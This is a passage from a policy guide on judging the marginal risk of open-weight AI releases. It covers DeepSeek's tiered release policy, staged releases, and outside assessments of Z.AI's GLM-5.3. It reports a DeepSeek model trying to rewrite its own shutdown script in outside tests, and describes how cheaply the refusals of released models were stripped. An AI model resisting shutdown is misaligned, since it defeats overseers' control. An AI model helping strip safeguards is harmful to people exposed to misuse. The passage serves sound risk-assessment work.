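A reviewer needs to estimate the release's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. For example, if a helpful-only version of a new model solves 60 of 100 cybersecurity tasks, that would be alarming if no downloadable model had solved more than 20, but unremarkable if several had already solved 60.

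Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, designed a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open models. Basdevant and colleagues list its six steps:

1. Specify the threat.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that already exist.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk.
5. Analyse how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
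6. State the uncertainty and the assumptions.

The steps on defences can change the answer, though they are easy to skip. For example, a new model may write fluent scam emails, but many free models already do. Email providers also block a lot of fraud by checking senders and links, and better prose doesn't affect those checks. The marginal risk would then probably be small even if the new model never refused such requests.

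Kapoor and colleagues found that the research available in 2024 was too limited to establish how much open models add to threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, compared with older technologies. They also found that people who disagreed about misuse had often studied different steps of the framework under different assumptions. A developer can't cite this work as proof that marginal risk is low, because the research was also too limited to rule out an increase.

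The cost measure C gives a simple way to express marginal risk for one dangerous ability:

C(after) = minimum of C(before) and C(release)

C(before) is the cost of the cheapest existing route, through any public model or other tool. If it is $300 and the new release adds a route that costs $500, a misuser's cost stays at $300. If the new route costs $50, the misuser's cost falls by $250.

### How to make the comparison

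Once a reviewer has test results, the first of four steps is to name the threat precisely, including who the misuser is and what they can afford. "Cyberattacks" is too broad, but "one skilled person with $10,000 breaks into a small company's network" is narrow enough to suggest both a test and a set of alternatives.

The reviewer then chooses the best alternatives that this person could use on a stated date. The strongest model overall may not be the strongest in the relevant field, and a slightly weaker model that runs on a home computer may be a more realistic choice. The comparison also includes modified models that people have already posted, search engines, textbooks and ordinary hacking software, but not models that rivals have announced and not yet released.

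The next step is to test every model on the same tasks, with the same tools, number of attempts and effort at elicitation. Scores copied from different developers' reports rarely meet this standard, since each developer uses its own agent software. To compare the model with non-AI tools, testers can give two groups of people the same harmless stand-in task and let only one group use the model.

Finally, the reviewer states the difference and its uncertainty. If p₁ and p₂ are the two models' success rates and each attempts n tasks, the 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly:

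1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

Suppose the new model solves 60 of 100 tasks and the best existing one solves 58. The difference is 2 points, but the margin of error is nearly 14, so the new model could be 12 points worse or 16 points better. A developer that reported "no meaningful increase" would be claiming too much. With 1,000 tasks, the margin would shrink to about 4 points. Comparing the models task by task usually narrows it further, because some tasks are hard for both. These margins don't account for weak elicitation, which can easily cause a larger error than chance does.

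### Like with like

The comparison is fair only if the models have had the same preparation.

| New checkpoint | Fair comparison |
|---|---|
| Base model | Downloadable base models, with equally good prompts or the same light tuning |
| Chat model as shipped | Downloadable chat models as shipped, without service-level safeguards |
| Chat model with its refusals removed | Other downloadable chat models with their refusals removed equally well |
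| Maliciously fine-tuned model | Other downloadable models after the same training |

An invented example shows how far a mismatch can mislead. It uses the safety-gap formula, which defines effective dangerous capability as accuracy multiplied by compliance. A new chat model has an accuracy of 80% and an existing one 70%. Both comply with 5% of dangerous requests as shipped and 95% after someone removes their refusals.

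| Model | As shipped | Refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| New | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Existing | 0.035 | 0.67 |

The fair comparison for misuse is between altered versions of both models. The new one scores 0.76 and the existing one 0.67, a modest increase. A developer could make the release look harmless by comparing the new model as shipped (0.04) with the altered existing one. The increase would look huge if a critic compared the altered new model with the existing one behind a hosted service's filters, which would score 0.035 at most.

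Filters alone can make a large difference. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) mentions outside tests in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them.

Closed models are still useful for judging capability. OpenAI, for instance, compared gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of its closed model o3. But misusers couldn't get that version of o3, so even if gpt-oss had only tied with it, releasing gpt-oss could still have added to what they could do.

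Comparing the new base model with existing base models, and the new chat model with existing chat models, shows what each checkpoint adds. To judge the release as a whole, the reviewer also has to compare the most dangerous version anyone could make from it with the most dangerous version anyone could make from existing models. A new base model might outperform every other downloadable base model on a harmful task and still add little risk, because modified chat models already perform that task better.

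### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy that makes comparisons like these part of its release decisions. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网), reports that DeepSeek had taken the summary off its website by 4 December and that copies were circulating on social media, but gives no reason for the removal. ChinaTechNews, writing slightly later, describes the policy as if it were in force and doesn't mention the removal. DeepSeek may have dropped the policy or only the web page, so a reviewer should check the company's Transparency Center before treating the rules as binding.

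As published, the policy commits DeepSeek to keep releasing open weights. It requires separate approvals for downloadable weights and the hosted service, so clearing a model for the hosted service doesn't clear its weights for download.

DeepSeek assesses every model in four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. The fullest press account is *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), by Cheng Qian of the technology outlet Zhidongxi. It lists three questions the tests must answer in order: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the release channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Before publishing weights, DeepSeek has to test the model without service-level safeguards, since downloaders won't have them.

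For each field, DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest downloadable model and leading closed models, and assigns it a tier. It ignores overall benchmark rankings, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

| Tier | Level in the risk field | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest downloadable model | Pass the standard assessment |
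| L2 | At or above that model, but below leading closed models | Pass further analysis, apply safeguards, consider a staged release and get committee approval |
| L3 | At or above leading closed models | Show a documented safety margin and get committee approval |

The further analysis at L2 and L3 compares the model with "red lines", levels of risk that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. The red lines draw on a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is separate from the one Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI. Five red lines cover the four fields, and each takes account of where the model will run, who poses the threat and which abilities would enable it. At L2, DeepSeek must also prioritize safeguards that keep working after release.

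The safety margin at L3 is the distance between a red line and the risk that remains after safeguards. DeepSeek can't publish the weights unless it finds such a margin in its analysis and records it internally. However, ChinaTechNews notes that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis. Outsiders may therefore learn that a margin exists but not how wide it is.

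The committee has at least seven members. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, they come from DeepSeek's management and its security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of those that manage releases. This separation is useful, but every regular member of the committee still works for the company.

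If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek's options include pausing the release, choosing another version of the model or removing the dangerous ability, according to *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026), a report from the Chinese outlet Phoenix (凤凰网科技). If the release goes ahead, the model card must confirm that DeepSeek did the assessment, name the risk fields, summarise the results and give the reasons for publishing.

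### An invented model in the tiers

Suppose a developer applies these rules to a new chat model and scores it out of 100 in each field, with higher scores meaning more dangerous ability.

| Risk field | New model | Strongest downloadable model | Leading closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 58 | 83 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 45 | 62 | 80 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 74 | 61 | 72 | L3 |
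| Loss of control | 33 | 47 | 70 | L1 |

The new model scores higher than even the closed one at manipulation. An overall ranking would make the release look unimportant, because the new model averages 53 and the downloadable one 57. The L3 rule applies if a model reaches L3 in any field, so the developer can't publish the weights without a documented safety margin for manipulation. The developer also has to meet the L2 conditions for cyberattacks. It could approve the hosted service separately.

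Two of the tiers depend on differences of only 2 points. If each score comes from 100 tasks, the cybersecurity result could belong in L1 and the manipulation result in L2. It is sensible to use the higher tier until a larger test gives a clearer result, because the developer can relax a restriction later but can't recall released weights.

### What the test leaves in place

The test without safeguards turns off only the service-level ones, so it doesn't remove the refusals a model learned in training. DeepSeek's policy treats the two separately. As 程 explains, one layer of protection consists of filtered pretraining data and later safety training, and another consists of the safeguards around the hosted service.

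The invented model's score of 45 for chemical and biological risks might therefore reflect refusals rather than ignorance, as the released gpt-oss's zero on a biology test did. If the invented model scored 70 with its refusals removed, and the downloadable model still scored 62 with its own refusals removed, the tier would change from L1 to L2. The developer would then need further analysis and committee approval, which had seemed unnecessary after the first test.

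DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so from one that has both the ability and the tendency, as 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. This distinction is sound for a hosted model, but if the weights are published, someone can train the model to have the tendency it lacked. The tier for an open release should therefore depend on ability, measured with a helpful-only or maliciously fine-tuned version. Press accounts of the policy mention no requirement to make either version.

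They also don't mention base checkpoints. They describe DeepSeek as assigning tiers to each model or "candidate release", which could mean one checkpoint or a whole bundle. If it means a bundle, a chat model's tier might cover a base model that nobody had tested. A base model also has no service-level safeguards, so turning them off for the test would change nothing. Until DeepSeek clarifies the rule, a reviewer shouldn't treat approval of a chat model as approval of its base.

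### Small increases add up

Critics of marginal risk can point out that many small increases add up to a large one. Suppose an ability costs $50,000 to obtain and each new release cuts the price by 10%. Every developer can truthfully report a modest effect, but after ten releases the price is about $17,400. The sixteenth release brings it below $10,000, which is within the budget of the lone skilled attacker in RAND's scheme.

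One remedy is to also compare the model with those available at a fixed date, and report both results. DeepSeek's policy is similar in part, because it requires risk estimates to record a model's cumulative contribution as well as its marginal one. But the policy doesn't give a starting date or a method for measuring the cumulative contribution, and its tiers depend only on current rivals.

The red lines also offer some protection, since they don't move each time a competitor releases a model. DeepSeek has to check them at L2 and above, which covers every release that raises the best downloadable performance in a field. But a model can make misuse cheaper without beating the best one available. A model that scores just below the leader but runs on a single gaming card would count as L1, even if the leader needs a room full of processors. A good comparison therefore includes the cost of running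 each model as well as its score.

### One release as the excuse for the next

Marginal risk also depends on the order of release. If the previous best score in cybersecurity was 58 and a developer publishes a model that scores 60, that model has to pass the L2 checks. A month later, a second developer following the same rules could treat a model that scores 59 as L1 and skip those checks. If the first developer made a mistake, the second would repeat it with less scrutiny. The L3 boundary also moves, because a model that matches the best closed systems this year may fall well behind them next year and still be just as dangerous.

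The second developer can correctly argue that releasing a model of similar strength changes little, because the first is already public and nobody can recall it. But this doesn't excuse the first release, or one by a developer that merely expects a rival to publish soon. Developers also should not use their own earlier releases to make a new one look harmless without reporting the total effect of the series.

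The same problem can arise within one release bundle. A developer could publish a chat model, wait until people have removed its refusals, and then argue that the base model adds nothing. That might be true of the base model, but the developer's own earlier release created the baseline. A fair assessment compares the whole bundle with what people could get before its first checkpoint appeared.

### Poorly tested rivals

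Developers usually know their own models best and have the strongest reason to test them thoroughly. If they test rivals' models with only basic prompts, those models score too low and the new release looks more dangerous than it is, as probably happened in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. It is more worrying when a developer runs a quick test on its own base model and compares the result with a rival's best published score, because it will then understate how much its release adds to what is already available.

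Ideally, a developer would put equal effort into getting the best performance from each model, but this takes a lot of time and money, and the developer may not know how to get the best from someone else's model. A reviewer can ask how much time and money went into each model, and whether the rival model scored at least as well on harmless tasks as its own developer reports. If it scored much lower, the test was probably poor. Where equal effort is impossible, the developer should state which model had the advantage and in which direction that would bias the result.

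### Does withholding a model protect anyone?

If an equally capable model is already free to download, keeping another one private takes nothing away from misusers, but it does take something away from researchers and defenders. Security teams can run open weights on their own machines, and outsiders can use them to build safety tools, both of which DeepSeek considers in its policy. This difference in who is affected is the best argument for judging a release by its marginal risk. A rule based only on absolute danger would block the twentieth model of a given strength as firmly as the first, even though blocking the twentieth would achieve very little.

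However, the argument holds only if the existing model is about as capable in the dangerous field, as cheap to run and as easy to alter as the new one. It also has to be downloadable. If the only alternative is a hosted service, someone the provider cuts off for misuse could turn to the newly published weights.

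## Decide who gets which checkpoint, and when

After testing its checkpoints and comparing them with existing models, a developer has to decide who gets each checkpoint. It can let a few testers use a model, sell access to it or publish its weights, and it can choose differently for the base and chat models.

### Six release routes

The table lists the main routes, from the most restricted to the most open.

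| Route | What the developer can learn | What it can still withdraw | Research it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted testers | Dangerous abilities and serious faults, if the testers are skilled and get the right variant | All access, as long as the model stays on the developer's servers | Confidential tests within agreed terms |
| Hosted service | What large numbers of people ask for, and how they try to get past refusals | Access for one user or for everyone | Studies of prompts and answers |
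| Hosted fine-tuning | What people train the model to do, and how training affects its restraint | Access, including to the trained versions | Studies of training, without a copy of the weights |
| Gated download | Who has the weights, and whatever those people report | Future downloads only | Nearly anything, including study of the model's internals, for approved people |
| Open chat weights | How soon outsiders remove the safeguards, and what they build | Nothing that people have already downloaded | Nearly anything with the chat model, by anyone |
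| Open base weights | What people make from the untuned model | Nothing that people have already downloaded | Studies of what pretraining taught the model and what later training changed |

The biggest step is from hosted fine-tuning to gated download, because copies then leave the developer's control. An application form may keep most people out, but a single recipient can spread the weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA 1, a family of base models, to researchers who applied. Within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. A developer that wants researchers to study a base model without this risk can keep the weights on its own servers and let approved people inspect and train the model remotely. This is more work for the developer and gives researchers less freedom, but the developer can still end their access.

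Thinking Machines thinks hosted fine-tuning gives users most of the benefits of openness while letting the provider monitor them and cut them off. It sells a hosted fine-tuning service called Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in recommending this approach. It also acknowledges that users could do more harm this way than through an ordinary hosted service. Qi and colleagues carried out their cheap attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo through a hosted fine-tuning service. A provider therefore has to test the versions its customers train.

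A hosted stage will probably reveal less misuse than would occur with open weights. The provider's filters stop some attempts, and people with the most to hide are likely to avoid a service that keeps records. The service's logs are good evidence of what users try under supervision, but weaker evidence of what people would do in private.

### Staging by audience, size or checkpoint

A developer can stage a release by offering the same checkpoint to a growing audience, publishing small models before large ones, or publishing one checkpoint of a model before another.

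OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest. It announced the language model in February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights, because it worried that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text. The 355-million-weight version followed in May, the 774-million version in August, and the full 1.5-billion version in November. All four were what we would now call base models, so they had no safety tuning to remove.

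OpenAI and outside partners used the time to gather evidence. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest. Releasing the largest model therefore seemed to add little risk, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But OpenAI did not fully control the timing, because two Brown University researchers had published their own copy of the full-size model in August.

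Irene Solaiman, who had worked on that release at OpenAI, later placed the options on a scale in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Its six levels, from least to most open, are fully closed, staged release, two kinds of hosted access, downloadable weights, and fully open. More openness brings more outside scrutiny but leaves the developer with less control. The scale is useful for a single model, but models in the same family can be at different levels. For example, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss as a reasoning model but kept the base model fully closed.

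Releasing small models first is cautious but gives limited evidence about the large ones. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the safety gap tends to grow with model size, so a large model can be dangerous even if a smaller version has caused no trouble for months. Size is also an unreliable guide to ability, as DeepSeek's Flash and Pro models showed.

Staging a release by checkpoint makes most sense when the chat model has a durable safeguard that people could bypass by using an open base model. The developer could publish the chat weights and let only vetted researchers study the base model. The following months would show how well the safeguard holds up. The restriction would be worth keeping unless outsiders learned to remove the safeguard with little effort. In that case, restricting the base model would no longer protect much, and the developer could publish it.

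### Thinking Machines' proposed stages

In 2026 Thinking Machines proposed a plan that stages access by audience. Each group gets access for a particular purpose:

- **Defenders** get early use of the hosted model, so that they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything similar.
- **Vetted defenders** get hosted fine-tuning, so that they can build protective tools. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.
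- **Vetted safety researchers** get access to the weights and internal workings.
- **The public** gets monitored access, which may reveal patterns of misuse before the controls come off.

At each step, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. The steps don't have to end in open weights, but a model that is too risky today may become safe to publish once defences improve. The plan has no separate rule for base models, although the stage for safety researchers would suit them well.

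Thinking Machines admits that it has not settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage. It also leaves open how much uncertainty is acceptable, what should pause the process and how to measure whether defenders are ready. Without answers, a developer could use the same plan to defend waiting two weeks or never publishing. The company has promised a more detailed framework. Inkling does little to test the plan, because Thinking Machines had concluded that the model was unlikely to add material risk.

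### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

GLM-5.3, a Z.AI model with about 753 billion weights, was a harder case. When Z.AI launched it on 14 August 2026, the company warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls, and at first let only selected security partners use it. Z.AI then broadened hosted access, according to Tse and colleagues.

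Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes the cyber ability as "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. Z.AI should still have expected the ability itself because, according to Axios, it had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks.

A researcher at Concordia AI welcomed the delay. According to the news report *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), the researcher knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying open weights. Concordia AI is not neutral here, since it wrote its framework for open models with Z.AI.

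Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, two weeks after the launch. It had released a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the day before. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article from a German site for IT professionals, reports that Flash has the permissive MIT licence and that the large model has similar terms with one extra condition. A company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a safety review by Z.AI before using GLM-5.3 commercially. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, also describes the condition and notes that anyone else may run, retrain and sell the model.

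The review clause does little to prevent misuse. It applies to the largest cloud companies, which are probably the most able to filter and monitor what their customers do. Criminals will ignore the clause, and it doesn't cover small hosts that have no filters.

### What outside assessors found

The first of four outside assessments came on 17 September from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. Anthropic's followed on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) compares the two sets of results. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) covers tests by the security research firm Irregular. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) describes an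 assessment by Japan's AI Safety Institute.

| Assessor | Published | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 17 September | The most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity so far, about four months behind the best US models |
| Anthropic | 29 September | Nearly as good at building attacks as Claude Mythos Preview, with refusals that are easy to get past |
| Irregular | October | Completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm has recorded for an open model |
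| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 30 October | More than twice its predecessor's ability to develop attack code |

Anthropic competes with Z.AI, whose GLM-5.3 is a cheap alternative to Anthropic's closed models. Vonk also points out that Anthropic ends its analysis by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. Readers therefore have good reason to check Anthropic's findings against the other assessors' findings.

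The findings agree on capability. Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. In a test of building attacks on known flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference well within the margin of error. In a second test, of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4%, Mythos Preview in 6% and GLM-5.2, the previous Z.AI model, in none. If GLM-5.3 in August roughly matched Mythos Preview in April, it was about four months behind, which is also CAISI's estimate.

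Anthropic interprets the rise from zero in the second test as crossing a threshold. Four successes in 100 tasks would be weak evidence for this by themselves, but Z.AI's own results show a similar jump. On ExploitGym, which also tests building attacks, GLM-5.2 solved 39 of 869 tasks within six hours and GLM-5.3 solved 130.

Anthropic's comparison of safeguards is less fair than its comparison of abilities. Its researchers tried three ways of getting past GLM-5.3's refusals, 50 times each in a simulated setting, and the model complied in 64%, 92% and 100% of attempts. Fasano and colleagues report that these attacks did not succeed against Claude. But two of the three attacks need more control over a model than Anthropic's hosted service allows, so outsiders can't try them on Claude. The result mostly reflects the difference between downloadable weights and a hosted service. It doesn't show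 that Z.AI trained its model less carefully, and many other open models would probably have failed too.

The finding still matters to anyone judging the release. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to remove the refusals and estimates that an experienced team could do it for $1,200. The altered model refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and answered science questions as well as before. Outsiders posted altered versions within days of the release.

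Z.AI does not appear to have replied publicly to Anthropic's findings. The closest thing to a reply is in the framework it wrote with Concordia AI, where Tse and colleagues present the GLM-5.3 release as an example of good staging. That passage mentions neither CAISI's assessment nor Anthropic's.

### What two weeks could achieve

The delay had three possible benefits: better safeguards, a head start for defenders, and evidence about whether to publish at all.

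Most of the new safeguards could not protect the downloaded model. Z.AI said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, but only the training is in the weights. CAISI had warned about this in its July assessment of GLM-5.2. That model resisted manipulative prompts better than other Chinese open models did, but NIST (2026) pointed out that people who run an open model themselves can get round its safeguards, however robust those are.

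Two weeks is also a short head start. Z.AI's partners could have found and fixed some flaws in that time, but many organisations take longer to install a fix. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open models perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Defenders with access to the best closed models had therefore had months to prepare, and the delay lengthened their lead by roughly a tenth. It may have helped defenders without that access more, but only if Z.AI had chosen them as partners.

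The delay could have been most useful for gathering evidence. Removing the refusals took Anthropic about 2,200 hours of processor time, which 64 processors could do in a day and a half. Z.AI could have made a similar variant, tested it and compared it with other open models before 28 August. It may have done so, but the model card gives no safety results. DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* mentions two weeks of evaluation with vetted security partners but gives no findings. KIberblick concludes that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved.

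It is also unclear what evidence ended the delay. Tse and colleagues write that Z.AI published the weights once it had completed its safety evaluations and release preparations. But a developer can complete an evaluation even if the model does badly on it, and Z.AI had announced the length of the delay before it had the results. A bad result might have changed the date, but Z.AI didn't say which results would. CAISI published its assessment 20 days after the weights came out, too late to affect the decision.

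A developer can avoid this problem by writing down the conditions for each stage before it begins. For a model like GLM-5.3, it might require that a version without refusals complete no more simulated attacks than the best model already available for download. If the model failed, the developer could wait until its partners had repaired an agreed share of the flaws the model had found before deciding again. The thresholds would be partly arbitrary, but outsiders could see whether the developer had met them, and the developer would find it harder to publish on schedule regardless of the test results.

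### Whether the release included a base model

The GLM-5.3 model card mentions no base checkpoint, but it states that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training. A reviewer therefore has to look for a base checkpoint under the older name too. If Z.AI had published one with GLM-5.2, leaving it out of the August release would not stop anyone from getting the base model of GLM-5.3.

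The new skill at building attacks came from post-training, so the shared base model would not have it, although a skilled team might be able to train it in. For cybersecurity, the finished model was therefore more dangerous to publish than the base model, and releasing it first while restricting the base model would have been the wrong order. Z.AI could have published the base model for researchers with less risk and held back the finished model for longer.

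Z.AI published the smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, before the large one. An assessment of the large model alone would have missed Flash, which may be the more convenient tool for an attacker. In one of Anthropic's sessions, Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack with 20 minutes of human attention. At Z.AI's prices, the run would have cost $20.40. Flash is also much easier to run than the large model, which needs 217 gigabytes of memory even in its most compressed form.

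### Green, yellow and red zones

Tse and colleagues' framework, from November 2026, gives developers a more formal way to choose a route. Developers weigh together where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. Under the framework, an open model counts as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because a developer can't control who uses open weights or how. The combined assessment places the model in one of three zones.

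| Zone | Remaining risk | Release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of feedback |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further safeguards | Restrict or stage the release, for example through vetted researchers, gated access or a hosted service |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release and reassess the model |

Unlike DeepSeek's tiers, which depend on how a model ranks against its rivals, a zone depends on the risk itself, so a rival's release doesn't automatically make the next release acceptable.

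For a model to be in the green zone, the remaining risk must be acceptable for "both the base model and potential post-release modifications", such as uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions. Here "base model" more likely means the model as released than the untuned checkpoint. The framework elsewhere uses the term for the model that other people modify, and a version can only be "uncensored" if the original model had some restraint to remove.

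On that reading, a developer could assess its chat model and some altered copies of it, then declare the release green without testing the untuned checkpoint left by pretraining. The framework has no separate rule for untuned checkpoints, but each checkpoint in the bundle is itself a model as released. The developer should therefore apply the test to each one and to the modified versions people could make of it. The bundle belongs in the worst zone that any of its checkpoints falls into.

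Moving from yellow to green is harder for open weights than for a hosted model. Tse and colleagues recommend reducing the risk step by step until it is acceptable. The developer of a hosted model can do this by adding filters or checking who its customers are, but neither measure protects open weights. Waiting therefore doesn't move an open model to green unless something else changes. Tests might show that the model is less capable than the developer feared, the developer might find a safeguard that lasts, or defenders might repair enough of the systems at risk.

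The framework uses GLM-5.3 to illustrate the staged routes of the yellow zone, but the model's weights are now fully open, which is the outcome for the green zone. Z.AI has not published evidence that an uncensored GLM-5.3 poses an acceptable risk. It released the weights before the framework came out, so it didn't break a rule it had already adopted. Its next release will show whether it applies the green zone's condition as written.

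### The case for full openness

Supporters of open release often argue that dangerous abilities will spread no matter what any one developer does. A column in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls keeping models with such abilities from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It predicts that these models will eventually run on ordinary desktop computers, and argues that governments should put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing their own systems and those of companies.

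Openness also helps defenders directly. KIberblick gives the example of a commercial model that refused to analyse a flaw in a volunteer maintainer's own software project. No provider can block such work on a model that people run themselves. Vonk, who usually argues for running models locally, adds that nobody can reprice such a model, quietly change it or take it away.

For base models in particular, Arcee AI and some participants in the Columbia Convening also made arguments based on research and diversity of values.

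The argument that abilities will spread anyway is strong over several years but weaker over several months. Even if attackers will eventually get an ability, defenders benefit from having it first, and a delay gives them time to use it. The column's advice to strengthen defences depends on that time. KIberblick also suggests that GLM-5.3 lowers the barrier for attackers less than the headlines imply, because someone who can afford the hardware could already have paid $20 for a hosted model. But a hosted model can refuse requests, and its provider can close an attacker's account.

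### The case for gating base models

Advocates of restricted access mostly write about models in general. Tse and colleagues argue that vetted access and controlled downloads keep many of the benefits of openness without the full risk of unrestricted release. Thinking Machines wants safety researchers to have access to weights because much of what the field knows about weak refusals came from studying open models.

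Both arguments apply well to base models. The people who most need an untuned checkpoint are researchers and companies building their own products. There are far fewer of them than chat model users, so vetting them is more practical than vetting the public. Restricting the base model also preserves the value of any durable safeguard in the chat model.

Requiring people to apply for access mainly disadvantages those the developer doesn't know or trust. A student in a country with few AI laboratories may have no institution to vouch for them, and a critic may doubt that the developer will approve their application. The developer also has an incentive to choose friendly researchers. An independent body could handle applications, but this would not prevent leaks.

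For many current models, the benefit of gating the base model doesn't outweigh the drawbacks, because the chat model's refusals are already easy to remove. Gating is easiest to defend when the base model would make it much easier to cause serious harm than anything else publicly available does.

### The case for withholding weights

Anthropic gives the clearest argument for withholding weights altogether. It limited Mythos Preview to trusted organisations through Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that participants used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This gave them a head start because attackers had nothing as capable at the time. OpenAI also requires organisations to register before using its strongest models for security work. Three days after GLM-5.3 launched, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with near-frontier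 cyber skills.

Both companies profit when customers can't download an equally good model, but this doesn't make the argument wrong. A hosted model lets the provider respond to abuse, and Anthropic's programme gave defenders several months, while Z.AI's delay gave them two weeks. But the provider decides who counts as a trusted defender, and everyone else depends on that decision. Withholding also protects people only until another developer publishes something similar, which took about four months in this case.

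Withholding only the base model gives even less protection, because outsiders can recover something close to it from the published chat model, as Jack Morris did with gpt-oss.

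## Check what the law counts as one model

After planning who will get each checkpoint, a developer has to check that the plan complies with the law wherever it publishes. When a release includes base and chat checkpoints, the main legal questions are whether they count as one model or two, which of them the developer must assess, and who is legally responsible for versions that other people make.

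### One lifecycle in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but they are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

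Section 2.2 of the guidelines is fairly clear on the first question. A model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pretraining run. Everything the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) later develops from that run belongs to the same model, whether before or after release. A base checkpoint and the chat model the provider makes from it are therefore one model.

Releases that developers present as separate products can also count as one model under the rule. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 would count as one model because they share a base model, even though GLM-5.3 is much better at building cyberattacks. gpt-oss and gpt-oss-safeguard would also count as one model. These examples apply the text of the guidelines and are not decisions by the Commission.

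### When the EU requires a safety assessment

The Act requires a safety assessment only for models with "systemic risk", meaning models so advanced that they could do harm on a large scale. It presumes this risk when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

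Many open models fall well below that line. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token. The smaller Olmo 3 model has seven billion weights and was pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of about 2.5 × 10^23 operations. That is above 10^23, the Commission's rough threshold for a general-purpose model, but only one-fortieth of the line for systemic risk. At that size, the Act doesn't require a safety assessment of either the base or the chat checkpoint.

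Above the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and then assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its lifecycle. The guidelines don't specify which checkpoints to test, but treating the base and chat checkpoints as one model probably widens the assessment. The duty covers the risks of the whole model, including those from any downloadable version that lacks safety tuning. A provider that had assessed only its chat model would therefore have a weak argument that testing one checkpoint is enough because the two are one model.

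The chat model's refusals can't exempt the family either. A provider may contest the systemic-risk label by showing that its model lacks the relevant capabilities, but the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to remove the label.

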